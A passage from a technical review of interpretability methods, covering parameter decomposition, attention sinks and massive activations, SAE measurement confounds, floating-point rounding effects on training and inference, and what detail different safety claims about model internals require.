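The same requirement discourages feature splitting. An SAE can tile a circle with ever narrower features because it activates only a few of them at a time. If a parameter decomposition did this, the ablation tests would leave many of the narrow pieces partly on, and their combined output would be too large and point the wrong way. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas larger transcoders kept splitting their features.

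After the researchers discarded importances below 0.1, a language model rated the pieces about as coherent as transcoder features. In one attention layer of the model they studied, one piece responds to the word "it" and another to newlines and the ends of texts. The researchers also used the pieces to edit how that model predicts emoticons, and the edit worked as intended.

### When the unimportant pieces act together

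With every piece on, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, compared with the original's 2.71, which mainly shows that the remainder is small. With random ablations, the loss rose to 2.84, equivalent to training with 27% of the compute. With the importances themselves as multipliers, it was 2.99, equivalent to 9% of the compute. The SAE in GPT-4 caused a similar drop in performance, but it replaced only one layer of a much larger model, whereas this decomposition covers all the layers of a model with 67 million parameters.

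A search for damaging combinations exposed a bigger gap. The table gives the divergence from the original predictions after longer and longer searches, which could change only pieces that the method had rated less than fully important:

| Search steps | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

After 20 steps, the model's text still made some sense, but after 160, its predictions were almost unrelated to the original model's. Pieces that hardly matter individually can therefore matter a great deal in the right combination, as can weak neuron activations that all push the same way.

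The implications for the model in ordinary use are less clear, because the search changes the weights differently at each token, which no text could do. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search would not be desirable. Still, the result means that "causally unimportant" holds for the ablations used in training and similar ones, but not for every possible combination.

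### Training a network to have small circuits

Neuron studies and parameter decomposition both try to explain networks that nobody designed to be readable. In 2025, OpenAI researchers described weight-sparse transformers, which are instead trained to be easier to read. The researchers force most of the weights to zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections and a task can run on a circuit small enough to read. Such a circuit consists of the model's own neurons and connections, rather than units from a dictionary or learned decomposition.

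Weight sparsity makes a model less capable for its size and has to be imposed during training. An explanation of a weight-sparse model also can't be assumed to hold for an ordinary model that does the same task, because the two may do it differently. To make a claim about a model already in use, researchers would have to show that its mechanisms match those of the sparse model, which requires the same interventions on the model in use that they had hoped to avoid.

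## Attention sinks and massive activations

Researchers often explain an attention head by where it attends. The Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, for example, attend to the name they copy. But in most trained transformers, the first token usually receives the most attention, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025) reports on a language model that gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink by the mismatch between how much attention it receives and how little information it carries.

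### Why a head needs somewhere to look

Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so a head always attends to something, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, attending mostly to a sink means the head copies almost nothing into the residual stream.

Suppose a head can attend to a sink and three ordinary tokens, A, B and C. For simplicity, let each value vector be a single number: 0.05 for the sink, and 1, 2 and 3 for A, B and C. An ordinary token has a score of 0 unless it is relevant, and the sink's score is always 5.

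| Situation | Sink | A | B | C | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant, no sink | – | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| Nothing relevant, with the sink | 0.980 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| C is relevant (score 8) | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.952 | 2.86 |

Without the sink, the head adds an average of three irrelevant values. With it, the head adds almost nothing unless another token's score comes close to the sink's 5 or exceeds it. If α is the sink's share of the attention, the output is always

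$$\text{output} = \alpha\, v_{\text{sink}} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar v$$

where $\bar v$ is what the head would have produced without the sink. The sink therefore works as a volume control, provided its own value vector is small. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, found unusually small value vectors at sink tokens in their models, as several earlier studies had in others.

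A head that gives nearly all its attention to a sink is *dormant* on that input, but the bottom row shows how the right token can make it active. In a circuit study, a head that is dormant on every test sentence will look irrelevant, even if it is active on other inputs. Dormant components were suggested as one possible reason the IOI circuit failed on romantic sentences, although nobody traced those failures to a sink. Dormancy is also easy to miss if one looks only at the first token, because punctuation can become a local sink (*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, 2026). Some models, such as DeepSeek-V4, have a built-in sink parameter, but their first token can still receive substantial attention.

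### How GPT-2 makes its first token a sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 small to three parts that work together:

1. *The first layer's MLP.* GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. The first MLP turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with enormous values at three of the 768 coordinates.
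2. *The key matrices.* Heads in later layers read strongly from those three coordinates when they compute the first token's key.
3. *The query bias.* Each head adds a fixed vector, $b_Q$, to every query, and this vector points in nearly the same direction as the first token's key.

The attention score from position i to position j includes the term $b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j)$, where $b_Q$ is the query bias, $W_K$ is the key matrix, and $x_j$ is the residual stream at j. This term doesn't depend on i, so it raises the first token's score by the same amount for every query position i.

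To test this account, the researchers ran the model on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, including ordinary language, maths problems and code. They measured the attention from the second half of each text to the first token, averaged over layers 4 to 11.

| Intervention | Attention to first token | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
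| Give position 1 the vector for position 2 | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the MLP's signals for positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw position vectors after the MLP | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Erase the first token's own vector | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Zero the key weights for the three coordinates | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100.0% |

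The controls make this convincing. Erasing the first token's identity or zeroing random key weights changes almost nothing, so the sink depends on position and on those particular coordinates. But the account is incomplete, because without the query bias the first token still receives 25% of the attention in this test, compared with about 3.4% under an even split. Ran-Milo and colleagues accept that other components must contribute.

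Ran-Milo and colleagues also argue that each part is not needed in some other model. They tested only GPT-2, so the evidence for this comes from earlier studies, which found sinks in models without query biases, in transformers without MLPs and in transformers without position encodings.

Sinks seem to form differently in other models. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the sink in Llama models to the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output contains nothing from other tokens, and the MLPs of the first two layers amplify this difference. In Mistral 7B, the sink depends instead on the special marker that opens each text. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker, the share of heads with a sink at the first position fell from 87% to 2% in Mistral, but only from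 94% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B.

The description "heads attend to the first token by default" fits all these models, but it is too coarse to predict what an intervention will do. Deleting one token removes the sink in Mistral and hardly affects it in Llama.

### From huge activations to identical keys

The three enormous coordinates in GPT-2 are examples of *massive activations*, values in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest and usually occur at sink tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, usually MLPs, write the values, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that they emerge abruptly in one layer. In seven models,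 over 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first in a text.

These values affect attention through normalisation. Before each attention or MLP block, most current models rescale the stream vector h, which has d coordinates:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

If two tokens have the vectors (1000, 1, 2, −1) and (1000, −2, 0, 1), normalisation turns them into about (2, 0.002, 0.004, −0.002) and (2, −0.004, 0, 0.002). The differences between them are now negligible, so a head computes nearly the same key for both. Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between such tokens in Llama 2 7B. A key that hardly changes between texts is a convenient default for a head to attend to.

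### Sinks without outliers, and outliers without sinks

Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur together. Sun and colleagues tested whether they are one mechanism by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changing one design choice at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of heads that attend strongly to the first token.

| Change | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
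|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalise each block's output | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalisation with a function of each coordinate | 61.0% | 153 |
| Add one gate per token | 31.2% | 316 |
| Add one gate per head | 6.4% | 186 |
| Train only on predictions with a long context | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalisation removed most of the outliers but left the sinks in place. A single gate per token shrank the outliers twelvefold, but many sinks remained. In the bottom row, the training loss covered only positions preceded by about a thousand or more tokens. Most sinks disappeared, but the outliers grew tenfold. None of these changes noticeably harmed the models' predictions. Massive activations are therefore one way to produce a sink, but a model can have either without much of the other.

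Attention sinks and the jump in activations can also appear at different layers. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that in Qwen3 a sink formed at layer 3 on 10 prompts and at layer 7 on 40, but the abrupt jump in activations came at layer 6 in both groups.

If sinks don't need huge activations, why do models learn them? Chen and colleagues look for the answer in training. The gradient that reaches the value vector of a token s is

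$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

where $a_{ts}$ is the attention from position t to the token, and $g_t$ is the gradient at that position's output. If a thousand later positions each give the first token half their attention, and their gradients agree, it receives 500 times the gradient of a single position. Normalisation weakens gradients roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the activation, so a huge activation protects the earlier layers from this pressure.

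To test the idea, Chen and colleagues trained models with a modified gradient for small value vectors. In one version, tested on a 300-million-parameter model, they left the forward computation unchanged. The massive activations still shrank and many of the sinks remained, which is good evidence that gradients cause the outliers, at least in a small Llama-like model. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) argues that gates shrink outliers in the same way, by weakening this gradient even when attention stays fixed.

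### What are sinks for?

The arithmetic of softmax shows what a sink can do for a head, but researchers disagree about why training produces so many. One explanation is that a sink is a *no-op*, a way for a head to do nothing, and the best evidence for this comes from gates. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's representation, so that a head could reduce its output directly. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models performed slightly better. Sun and colleagues found that the gate has to respond to the context. The sink ratio stayed above 41% when the gates were the same for every input.

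Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, also support the no-op account. They trained tiny models to look up a value in a sequence. Models that also had to predict the next token at every position gave the first token 31.6% of their attention. This fell to 4.9% in models that only had to answer the final question, and they did no worse at the task. This suggests that sinks come from the many positions where a head has nothing useful to add. Gating had no clear effect on sinks in these models, but this is weak evidence against the account because the gates had stayed mostly open after a short training run.

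Another explanation treats the sink as an *implicit bias*, a constant that the model can use even though the architecture doesn't supply one. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Mingjie Sun and others, in which massive activations did not form when the architecture had explicit, learnable bias parameters. That result is about massive activations rather than sinks, and the two don't have to occur together. Also, if the sink's value vector is small, the constant it adds to the head's output is small too. The sink then acts mainly as a bias on the attention scores, which is hard to distinguish from a no-op.

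Barbero and others proposed in 2025 that sinks limit *over-mixing*. Each attention layer averages information across positions, so after many layers the tokens could become too similar. A sink can limit this because it scales down everything else the head copies. This explanation seems to predict at least as many sinks when there is more text to mix, but most sinks disappeared when Sun and colleagues trained only on long contexts. Sun and colleagues think sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

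In the *geometric anchor* account, from Ruscio and others, the sink is a fixed reference point for the other tokens' representations. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues found that the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction on every input. Yang and Song changed later sinks by altering how the hidden states were spread across directions, without changing the current layer's attention. The edit weakened sinks in two models and strengthened them in a third. This shows that geometry affects sinks, but the anchor account requires the reverse, that sinks organise the geometry. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) found that MLPs use a shared reference direction, but that training moves it away from the sink.

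The no-op account has the most direct experimental support, though a constant token could serve several of these purposes. None of these purposes requires a sink. Peng and colleagues trained billion-parameter models in which the first token had its own reserved coordinates. These models had more sinks than the baseline and averaged 54.6% across six benchmarks, compared with 52.3% for the baseline. A gated model with almost no sinks also averaged 54.6%.

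### What attention maps and patching miss

An attention map overstates how much a sink contributes to a head's output. In the middle row of the softmax example, the sink receives 98% of the attention but contributes only 0.05 to the output. Researchers have measured both the high attention to sinks and their small value vectors, but how badly this mismatch misleads someone reading a particular map is an inference and depends on the head. Deleting the first column of the map would lose information, because the attention there shows how much the head's output is reduced.

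Explanations of a modified model can miss this mechanism entirely. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports that the version of GPT-2 retrained to attend to fewer positions had much smaller attribution graphs, but it also gave the first token almost no attention from layer 5 onwards. The smaller graphs therefore can't show what the original model does with its sink in those layers.

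Patching can miss a circuit's dependence on the attention sink because of the model's architecture. The first token can attend only to itself, so its activations are identical in any two prompts that begin with the same word. The clean and corrupted sentences about the flowers both begin with "When", so copying the first token's activations from one to the other changes nothing. If the first words differ, copying should still have very little effect, and so should replacing the sink's normalised vector with an average, because that vector is nearly the same across prompts. These predictions are inferred from the measured similarity of sink tokens. Patching can still detect a change in how much a head uses the sink, since that varies between prompts, but a circuit's recovery score, however high, is measured with the sink already working.

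Removing the sink, however, can disrupt the model, as can removing other constant signals that zero ablation erases and resampling preserves. Rizwan and colleagues describe the best-known case, in which the researchers who named attention sinks had a model drop its oldest tokens from a long text to save memory. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, jumped by orders of magnitude as soon as the first few tokens were gone, and keeping four of them restored it. This may be because, as the top row of the softmax example suggests, heads that had been adding almost nothing start adding an average of irrelevant values once the sink is gone.

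The paper on MLP gate thresholds, however, cites a 2025 finding that suppressing massive activations is harmless in some models. When Peng and colleagues removed Mistral's opening marker, and with it nearly all the sink, the loss on short texts fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Researchers therefore need to test each model to find out whether it depends on its sink.

### When one direction dominates the score

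Massive activations also distort measurements that add up squared coordinates. Suppose two vectors share one coordinate of 1,000, and their remaining coordinates form perpendicular vectors of length 100. Their cosine similarity is 0.99 even though they have nothing else in common. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates dominated the similarity between words in context in real models. Checks on how far a patched activation lies from natural ones are probably distorted in the same way unless they rescale each coordinate.

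For feature dictionaries, the measurements are recent and detailed. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten language models and found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If w is that direction's share, an SAE's unexplained variance is

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{direction}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

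SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so their total explained variance mostly reflects this easy task. The SAEs tested on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

The dominant direction also distorts rankings of which features matter most. Suppose it is (1, 0), and an SAE represents it with two features, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). With both at strength 5, they add up to (8, 0). Deleting the first leaves (4, −3), which halves the signal and introduces a −3 that was not in the activation. The feature looks important because removing it leaves the other feature's second component uncancelled. Another training run may split the direction differently. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Delisle and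 Tan reproduced at least 88% of the damage in the four models they tested by removing only the parts of the features outside the dominant direction, which supports the cancellation explanation.

The ranking also depends on how one removes a feature. When Delisle and Tan replaced a GPT-2 feature's activation with random draws from its usual values at every token, only 4% of the top 50 features recurred in another run. When they replaced it only at tokens where the feature was already active, 83% recurred.

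One remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving out the first token is less reliable. It cut the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

The problem doesn't affect every dictionary. The two Gemma 2 models had reproducible top features from the start, and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 largely avoid the inflated scores because they normalise each activation first. Even with the remedy, dictionaries aren't stable in general, since only 44% to 68% of all features recur between runs. But for an affected model, a reported 99% of variance explained is a poor measure of how much of the text's content the features capture.

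## Numerical precision and rounding

Interpretability researchers usually describe a network as real-valued mathematics, but a deployed model rounds most of its results. The difference is big in principle. The proof by Sutter and colleagues that any algorithm fits any network requires a single activation to encode the whole input, while a 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values. In practice, the difference matters only if rounding changes a model's behaviour and an explanation that ignores rounding is wrong as a result.

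### Numbers with gaps between them

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a fraction, which sets its digits. The usual format for training large models is bfloat16, which has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. Bfloat16 covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but much less precisely (Qiu and Yao, 2025, *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*).

Seven fraction bits divide the interval between consecutive powers of two into 128 steps. From 256 to 512, the steps are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule rounds ties to the number whose last fraction bit is 0, so the result is 256 and the added 1 is lost.

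| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number after 1 | 256 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.0000001 | 257 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.001 | 257 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 1.008 | 256 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 1.125 | 256 |

Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. Hardware usually reduces this effect by keeping the running sum in FP32 and rounding only the final result to bfloat16. The gaps between representable values also grow with the size of the number. The largest activation in one of the models that Sun and colleagues trained to study attention sinks was 3,818. Near that value, bfloat16 numbers are 16 apart, so adding 5 would change nothing.

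### A chip and a "linear" network

A system can depend on details that its natural description leaves out. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, showed this with a chip that has logic cells software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. It had no clock, and its cells responded within nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Thompson started with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that configure a 10 × 10 block of cells. A genetic algorithm tested each setting on the real chip for five seconds, favoured the best, and mixed and mutated them. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly.

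To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and kept every change that did no harm, in effect a search by ablation. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Several of these had no route to the output through the chip's wiring. Fixing one of them made the circuit fail badly, even though no other cell used the value it computed. Thompson suggested that such cells affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A wiring diagram, the obvious way to explain a digital chip, would have shown these cells as irrelevant.

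As also happens in neural networks, the search's automatic test missed a few cells that had little effect individually, but holding all of them constant did noticeable damage. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch the rare errors. The circuit was also fragile because it depended on physics. It worked over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved but began to flicker outside it, and its score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

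OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) is a closer parallel to language models because the hidden function was in the arithmetic. The network classified handwritten digits using three linear layers with nothing nonlinear between them. In exact mathematics, three such layers are equivalent to one. But the software replaced FP32 results smaller than 2⁻¹²⁶ with zero, which is called *underflow*. The researchers divided the activations by 2¹²⁵, so 0.6 stayed nonzero and 0.4 became zero. This threshold is nonlinear, so the three layers could do more together than any one of them could alone.

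Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, could not use the threshold because it treats the arithmetic as exact. The researchers instead used evolution strategies, which estimate gradients by changing the weights at random and running the network. Test accuracy rose from 92% with backpropagation to 96.7%. Explaining the better network by multiplying its three matrices together would give a linear classifier that behaves differently.

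Neither experiment shows that language models do anything similar. Both searches scored candidates by their performance on the real device, and OpenAI deliberately moved the activations to a scale where underflow matters. Backpropagation ignores rounding when it computes gradients, so a language model is probably less likely to learn to use rounding, though rounding can still affect what the model learns.

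### Rounding errors that add up in training

Rounding errors usually do little harm because about as many go up as down, but Qiu and Yao found a case where they don't cancel. FlashAttention is a widely used program that computes attention in blocks to save memory. For over two years, people who trained GPT-2 with it in bfloat16 had reported that the loss could suddenly explode after several thousand steps. Qiu and Yao traced this to the second layer. The failure still occurred when only that layer used FlashAttention, and replacing FlashAttention in that layer alone prevented it.

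The program first subtracts the highest score from every score and takes the exponential, so the highest-scoring token, or each token tied for highest, gets a provisional weight of exactly 1. Multiplying by 1 leaves the digits of a token's value vector unchanged, and two such values between −2 and −4 often add up to a number exactly halfway between two bfloat16 numbers. Without other contributions, these halfway sums would round up about as often as down. But the sum also includes small contributions from other tokens, and if those are negative too, they push every halfway sum past the midpoint, so it rounds to the more negative number. In one example, the exact sum was −4.70399, just past the midpoint of −4.703125, and it became −4.71875.

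These rounding errors pushed the weights in a consistent direction at every step until training collapsed. Attention sinks make the problem more likely because they receive the highest scores. Qiu and Yao fixed it by subtracting a different number when several tokens tie, so that no provisional weight is exactly 1. This change makes no difference to the attention in exact mathematics, but with it the program trained successfully.

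*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, September 2026) describes a less obvious failure in a 450-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens with the newer FlashAttention-3. Training looked healthy for the first half, but then the gradients grew a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 nats higher than with FP32 attention. Freezing the model and recomputing the gradients of two attention layers in FP32 shrank the overall gradient by a factor of more than a hundred.

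Part of the cause was a known rounding error in the softmax. The rest came from rounding the gradients of the attention scores. For each query, these should add up to zero, because raising every score equally leaves the attention unchanged. After rounding they may have a small sum ρ, which adds a false term to the query's gradient:

$$\text{false term} = \alpha\,\rho\,\bar{k}$$

Here α is the factor that scales attention scores, and $\bar{k}$ is the average key, weighted by attention. In an example with four tokens, the score gradients are 1.0029, −1, −0.0029 and 0, which sum to 0. The first rounds to 1, so the sum after rounding, ρ, is −0.0029. If α is 1/8 and every key has 65,536 as its first coordinate, the query's gradient at that coordinate is about −24 instead of 0.

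Chen and colleagues restored the zero sum after rounding, which made each training step 4.7% slower. They then compared models that differed only in how they computed attention. The middle columns describe one of the affected layers after 33.6 billion tokens:

| Attention computation | Typical score | Queries with over 99.9% of attention on one token | Final loss compared with FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
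| FlashAttention-3 | 51,057 | 99.4% | 0.2 higher |
| With the softmax error repaired | 49,158 | 99.6% | 0.01–0.02 higher |
| With the zero sum also restored | 7 | 0% | Same |
| FP32 | 7 | 0% | – |

The second row is the most important for interpretability. That model trained smoothly and performed almost as well as the FP32 one, but one of its layers worked completely differently. A researcher could correctly describe that layer's heads as attending to a single token without mentioning rounding. But she would be wrong to infer that the model learned this because it was useful, since the same model trained with accurate gradients did slightly better without it.

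Both studies used small models, so it is unclear how often this happens in larger ones. Qiu and Yao's earlier fix also did not work when Chen and colleagues tested it. Training with the released code stalled within the first few billion tokens because the code's adjustment caused underflow.

### Attention sinks in eight bits

Rounding can also remove information when a trained model runs. Some programs convert the provisional attention weights to FP8 before multiplying them by the value vectors. Lau (2026), in *P-Cast Precision in FP8 Attention*, calculates that in the E4M3 version of FP8, weights below 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00098) become zero. A token whose score is 7 below the maximum has a provisional weight of e⁻⁷ (about 0.00091), so the token contributes nothing to the output. Multiplying every weight by 2⁸ before the conversion and dividing the result by 2⁸ afterwards preserves the token's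 contribution, because its weight becomes 0.233, which FP8 stores as 0.234.

Losing one such token would hardly matter, but a sink can put thousands of tokens below the threshold at once. Lau simulated this with 4,096 tokens, of which four were sinks:

| Average lead of the sinks' scores | Share of other tokens lost, no scaling | Share lost, scaling by 2⁸ | Attention on all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
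| 5 | 22.3% | 0% | 88.0% |
| 7 | 82.0% | 0% | 51.7% |
| 9 | 99.5% | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| 12 | About 100% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

The damage is greatest at a lead of about 7, where the other tokens still receive half the attention but most of them drop out. At a lead of 12, nearly all of them drop out, but this matters little because they had almost no influence. An attention map computed in FP32 would not show that any tokens had dropped out.

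The order of processing also matters because the program works through the text in blocks and subtracts the highest score so far. If it begins at the start of the text, the sink sets that maximum immediately. If it begins at the end, it converts the ordinary tokens' weights before the sink can push them below the threshold. FlashAttention-3 and its successor already process the text in reverse and scale by 2⁸, so this loss should be rare in models that use them. Other programs work differently, and Lau reports that the scaling factor in one of them was raised from 1 to 2⁸ because of this analysis.

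### One prompt, several answers

A language model often produces different text from the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where it always outputs the token with the highest logit. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size (the number of prompts processed together). For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of maths problems, over 90% of the answers differed between combinations in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

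One explanation for the differences is that parallel threads on the GPU finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets identical bits each time, and a model's forward pass normally contains no operation that depends on which thread finishes first. The variation comes from the batch size. A server processes requests from many users together, and its GPU programs, called kernels, split long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the answer to one person's prompt depends on how busy the server is.

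*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also reports that one prompt, run 1,000 times, produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical when the kernels added numbers in the same order for every batch size. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the model had 235 billion parameters, and the differing completions matched for the first 102 tokens. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how an open-source inference engine built on the same approach.

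Running a prompt in a different batch sometimes changes the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared running a prompt alone with running it in four kinds of batch. The output changed only in a batch of eight identical prompts, where it differed from token 58 onward, and stayed the same in the larger batches.

Changes in output caused by rounding begin where the model's top two logits are nearly tied. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in bfloat16 and FP16 on the same hardware, and 49–100% of the outputs differed, depending on the model and task. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model on maths problems, 59 of 100 outputs differed. In 30 of those, the top two logits were exactly equal in bfloat16 at the point they measured. In outputs that stayed the same, the typical gap between the top two logits was about 5.9.

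Rounding can produce exact ties between logits. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.03 and 19.98 both become 20. FP16 has steps of 0.016 in this range, so the two logits remain different. A token changes when rounding shifts the difference between two logits by more than the gap between them.

Near ties may be rare, but a longer answer is more likely to contain one. If each token independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a 100-token answer stays the same 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. After the first change, the model continues a different text, so the differences can grow quickly. For the reasoning model that Yuan and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of answer length between combinations was about 9,000 tokens on competition problems.

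### When can an explanation ignore rounding?

Rounding adds little noise to most circuit studies. Du and colleagues report that a logit typically changes by about 0.026 between bfloat16 and FP16. If errors in GPT-2 small are similar, they are about a hundredth of its average logit difference of 3.56 on the IOI task. Averaging over many sentences would shrink them unless they are biased. Rounding could explain a patch that shifts the logit difference by 0.02 on one prompt, but not one that shifts it by 1.

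Models also seem to need little precision for much of what they do. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that transformers with rounded activations can carry out any computation, given enough layers, width and chain-of-thought steps. In the paper's constructions, every value in the residual stream is −1, 0 or 1. The proof doesn't show that trained models work this way. But when Brösamle and Eckstein trained small models to solve Sudokus step by step, moving from 16-bit to 32-bit precision had a negligible effect.

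Different text often leads to the same result. On programming problems, Du and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model wrote exactly the same code in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but its programs had the same test result 97.6% of the time. But on maths problems, 19% of the same model's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Yuan and colleagues found that their reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 percentage point on the larger set of maths problems, where over 90% of its answers had changed. The standard deviation was 9 points on a competition with 30 problems.

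Rounding therefore comes close to Woodward's weaker kind of irrelevance, in which a detail matters only at exceptional values. An account of which heads raise the logit for "Mary" is still correct if rounding decides a near tie between tokens later in the text. Rounding is much more likely to falsify a prediction of the exact words or a claim that a model will never produce a certain output. One run at temperature zero can't establish either, because rounding could settle a near tie differently in another batch.

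Ignoring rounding is hardest to justify when researchers explain one numerical version of a model and a company deploys another. *Quantisation* stores a trained model's weights or activations in fewer bits to save memory and time. Du and colleagues compared the two 16-bit formats and found errors of similar size inside the layers whether or not a token changed. Recomputing only the final matrix in FP32, and only at near ties, raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU. When they used FP8 for every linear layer, the same repair gained only 1 point, because most of the error came from earlier layers. Those layers contain the heads, neurons and features that explanations refer to, so an explanation of a 16-bit model is less certain to hold for its 8-bit copy.

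Crude quantisation can erase features from the residual stream. Suppose an engine stores a residual stream vector as whole numbers from −127 to 127 with one common scale. If the largest activation is 3,818, each step is worth about 30, and every value between −15 and 15 becomes zero. Any feature that depends on those values disappears at that token, even if its direction and label were correct in the original model. A separate scale for each small block of values limits the damage to the block that contains the outlier.

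A model can behave differently at full and reduced precision in ways that matter for safety. Researchers who want to apply a circuit or feature to a quantised model should therefore repeat their interventions on that model, with the kernels and batch sizes it will use.

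## How detailed an explanation a safety claim needs

An explanation that leaves out rounding, backup heads or an attention sink can be good enough, depending on what it is used to show. Safety arguments based on a model's internals usually make one of four kinds of claim. Each kind needs a different level of detail (grain), range of inputs (coverage) and share of the model explained (completeness).

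| Claim | Grain | Coverage | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution: this mechanism contributes to the behaviour | Any unit that researchers can change separately | Some inputs where the behaviour occurs | Not needed, since other mechanisms may contribute too |
| Detection: this detector works on such inputs | Any signal that tracks the property | Inputs like those in use, including attacks | Not needed |
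| Absence: the model does not have this behaviour | Fine enough that the behaviour can't fit into what the explanation omits | Every condition that might trigger it | Nearly total |
| Bound: no input makes the model exceed this limit | Any, if the proof assumes the worst about omitted detail | Every permitted input | Total, but worst-case allowances can replace explanations |

The two-neuron network with the hidden exception shows the difference. Its output is a + b, but the sign flips when a − b exceeds 5. A couple of experiments can show that both neurons contribute to the output, and the exception doesn't affect that conclusion. The claim that the output is never negative is false, but testing only activations from 0 to 5 would not reveal this. The output's size never exceeds a + b, and one can prove this without knowing when the sign flips. A bound can therefore rest on a coarser explanation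 than a claim of absence, as long as the bound is loose enough to cover whatever the explanation omits.

### What an average can hide

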